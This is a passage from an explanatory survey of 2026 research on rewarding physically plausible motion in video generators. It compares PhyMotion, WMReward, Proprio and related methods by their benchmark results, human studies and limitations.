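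PhyMotion's scoring involved no people, but the team tested it against human judgements. In the 1,200 comparisons described earlier, its scores agreed with people about 80% of the time, excluding ties. Its overall score correlated with their judgements at 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the best existing measure, VBench-2.0's human anatomy score, and 0.16 for VideoReward's motion score. The contact score best predicted people's judgements of balance, as expected if it measures what the team intended.

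The team then trained two small generators on the reward. For one of them, Causal Forcing, people compared the trained version with the original and with other generators, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Training raised the rating from 1553 to 1621, which corresponds to the trained version winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Wan 2.2, which has more than ten times as many parameters, scored 1604.

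Both generators also produced much less movement. VBench's dynamic degree fell by 35% for Causal Forcing and by 55% for FastWan. The team suggest that training removed jittery faults but also made movement more cautious. The reward favours caution because standing still takes little effort and keeps the centre of mass above the feet. A real runner's centre of mass is often not above the feet, so the contact score can penalise a correct sprint.

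Follow-up checks suggest the loss of movement did limited harm. The share of clips rated as showing the whole requested action, using Gemini, rose from 13.9% to 21.5%. People judged the pace appropriate in nearly 90% of clips both before and after training, although the share they found too slow rose from 3% to 8%.

A much simpler measure can also predict what people prefer. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (Ashutosh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary object detector's confidence that the figure in each frame is human. A distorted body lowers this confidence, and the score depends on the worst run of six consecutive frames. This score alone would reward a clip of someone who crouches for a backflip but never jumps, so the team added a second score for how well five moments in the clip match written descriptions of the action's stages.

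The combined reward, which uses no labels on generated video, chose the clip that people preferred 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for VBench-2.0's trained detector of human anomalies. But the reward measures whether the figure looks like a person doing the right things. Someone who hangs motionless at the top of a jump could still get a high detection score, whereas PhyMotion is designed to catch that fault.

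### Scoring a clip by how predictable it is

Rules like these have to be written for each kind of motion. A network that predicts real video could, in principle, check any event. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, first released in January. Their reward, WMReward, uses V-JEPA 2 in four steps:

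1. V-JEPA 2 encodes the opening frames of a short window of the generated clip, for example eight frames out of 16, and predicts the encoding of the rest.
2. It then encodes the whole window, which gives the actual encoding of those later frames.
3. The program compares the predicted and actual encodings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. The window moves along the clip, and the program averages the results.

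The outcome is a surprise score:

surprise = average of [1 − cos(predicted encoding, actual encoding)]

A similarity of 0.9 gives a surprise of 0.1, and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.4. The paper's formula labels surprise as the reward, but its text makes clear that a closer match earns a higher reward.

WMReward can be used in two ways without retraining the generator. The first is best-of-N selection, which makes N clips and keeps the least surprising one. This weights a clip's original probability by F^(N−1), where F is the share of the generator's clips that score lower. With 16 candidates, a clip that scores higher than 90% of the others gets about 21% of the weight of the best clip, while an average one gets only about 0.003%. The second is guidance during denoising, as in Flow-NRG. The team also combined the two.

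They tested all three on Physics-IQ, which compares generated clips with filmed experiments. MAGI-1 is an open generator with 24 billion parameters, and vLDM is a diffusion model with five billion.

| Generator and input | Ordinary sampling | Guidance only | Best of 16 | Best of 16 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, three seconds of video | 55.2 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| MAGI-1, one image | 29.8 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
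| vLDM, one image | 27.8 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2, one image | 38.3 | not reported | 44.4 | not reported |
| Sora 2, one image | 42.3 | not available | 46.4 | not available |

Almost all of the gain came from selection. Guidance alone had a negligible effect, and Yuan and colleagues note that the reward can be unreliable early in denoising because clips are still blurry. Selection by Qwen3-VL, a VLM judge, raised or lowered the scores by less than a point, so V-JEPA 2's predictions contained useful information that the VLM's answers lacked.

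It is less certain that this information is about physics. A clip is easy to predict if little happens in it or the camera stays still. Physics-IQ heavily penalises unwanted camera movement, so choosing steadier clips could raise the score without making any event more plausible. Measuring the amount of movement would have helped to settle this, but the team's checks of visual quality don't include it. In addition, V-JEPA 2's prediction error did no better than chance at identifying the more plausible of two clips in the PHYPROBE comparison.

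On the first VideoPhy benchmark, using WMReward to select the best of eight clips raised the share of MAGI-1's clips that passed an automatic physics test from 25.0% to 32.8%, but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54.4% to 45.3%. WMReward does not use the prompt, so it can give a higher score to a predictable clip that leaves out the requested action.

People saw smaller differences. The paper gives two figures for each human comparison, based on different ways of treating neutral answers. On the Physics-IQ scenes, people found WMReward's clips more plausible in 55–59% of comparisons for MAGI-1 and 53–55% for vLDM. With 198 comparisons for each generator, chance could explain the vLDM result. On 100 VideoPhy clips, the figures were higher, at 59–70% for MAGI-1 and 56–62% for vLDM, and people noticed hardly any loss in how well the clips matched their prompts. The 11.4% improvement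 in win rate mentioned in the paper's summary is the gap between 55.7% and 44.3% for MAGI-1 on VideoPhy, averaged over physics, visual quality and match with the prompt. It is the largest of the four gaps the team measured.

The method also takes a lot of computation, which must be repeated for every new clip. MAGI-1 needs 266 seconds on eight H200 processors to make one clip. Making 16 in a row takes about 71 minutes, and adding guidance raises this to nearly six hours. On Physics-IQ, guidance raised MAGI-1's score by 1.7 points when it started from video and lowered it by 0.3 points when it started from an image.

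### Using the generator's own signals

V-JEPA 2 is a separate network with its own training data. In *Proprio* (May 2026), Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues instead had the generator score its own clips. Like Flow-DPO, Proprio uses the generator's error in predicting the velocity on a noisy copy of the clip, and a lower error gives a better score. It averages this error over several samples of noise at several noise levels. It gives less weight to levels where the error varies a lot between samples, and one version mainly counts the moving parts of the picture. Medium noise worked best, because with very little noise the prediction depends mostly on local detail, and too much noise leaves hardly any of the clip.

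As a first check, the team paired real videos with physically flawed versions from the same generator. The generator had a lower error on the real video in 82.2% of pairs, although one might expect it to predict its own output better. But real and generated clips differ in more than physics, so the figure has the same weakness as PhyProbe's results on such pairs.

The next table compares ways of choosing one of 16 clips on Physics-IQ. TurboWan 2.2 is a faster version of Wan 2.2 that uses only a few denoising steps. The Proprio figures are for the version that combines the whole picture with the moving parts.

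| Selection method | Wan 2.2 (5B) | TurboWan 2.2 (14B) | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, a VLM judge | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| WMReward | 32.4 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| Proprio | 32.5 | 35.1 | 35.1 |

Proprio and WMReward perform almost equally well, so this kind of selection may not need an external world model. Proprio can also improve a clip by adjusting the average and spread of its starting noise and generating it again. For TurboWan 2.2, this raised the Physics-IQ score from 32.2 to 35.8 with a single clip, and to 37.5 when the team first picked the best of eight.

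In a small human study with 330 responses, people found the adjusted clip more plausible than the original in 66.7% of comparisons. They also favoured clips with high Proprio scores over clips with low ones in 67.3% of comparisons. The second figure probably overstates the benefit of selection, because without it a user would get an average clip, not a low-scoring one.

A generator cannot use this score to correct errors it has learned. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that Proprio cannot recover movements missing from the generator's training. In the LikePhys tests, several generators predicted impossible motion in waving cloth more accurately than possible motion. Choosing the clip with the lowest error would tend to select the impossible motion in these cases.

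Where Esmati and colleagues looked at a generator's errors, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, looked at the activity in its middle layers. They trained a small network to predict people's physics ratings from this activity. It ranked a plausible clip above an implausible one up to 68% of the time, even when the clips were still noisy. The signal transferred poorly between generators. A simpler classifier trained on one generator's clips averaged 61% on other clips from that generator and 54% on clips from a different one.

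This method still depends on human labels, but it makes selection faster. The program starts generating four clips, drops two while they are still mostly noise, and drops another later. For CogVideoX-2B, this gave results as good as finishing all four and took 37% less time. V-JEPA 2 can't easily be used this way because it needs a reasonably clear clip to encode.

### Which laws can a program check?

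Le and colleagues suggest that their approach could work for any physical law whose quantities a program can estimate from video. Constant acceleration is close to the easiest case, because the program only has to estimate velocity. Checking that solid objects don't disappear or pass through one another is also fairly easy if the program can track them and estimate their depth.

Collisions are harder to check because momentum depends on mass, which a camera doesn't record. The program can check a collision between two identical balls by comparing their velocities before and after, without knowing their mass, but this doesn't work when a steel ball hits a hollow plastic one painted to look the same. WMReward doesn't solve this problem, since Yuan and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent.

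The equations for fluids are well known, but they involve pressure and viscosity, which video doesn't show directly, and optical flow is unreliable on clear or foaming water. A program could check that the amount of water stays the same when someone pours it from one straight-sided glass into another, but this would test little of how the water moves in between. A simulator can produce a correct splash, but two real splashes from the same cup differ in detail, so a reward like PISA's would penalise many correct splashes.

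WMReward can score a splash without a rule for splashes, but its results on fluids are inconsistent. On VideoPhy prompts about two fluids mixing or meeting, best-of-eight selection raised the physics pass rate from 33.5% to 36.4% for MAGI-1 but lowered it from 30.2% to 26.9% for Wan 2.2. Adding guidance to the selection raised MAGI-1's rate to 52.7%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only about 55 prompts, so a few clips could change them considerably.

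Fracture poses a further problem because its outcome depends on tiny flaws in the material, so a plate can break in many ways. A reward that penalises new objects would penalise every shard. The program could check that the pieces add up to the original plate, but only if most of them stay in view.

Heat may be the hardest to check, because ordinary video shows its effects but not temperature. Even to check that ice melts in a hot pan, a program has to recognise the ice, work out that the pan is hot and allow for the time melting takes. At present this requires a VLM or another learned judge, and people would still have to check its output.
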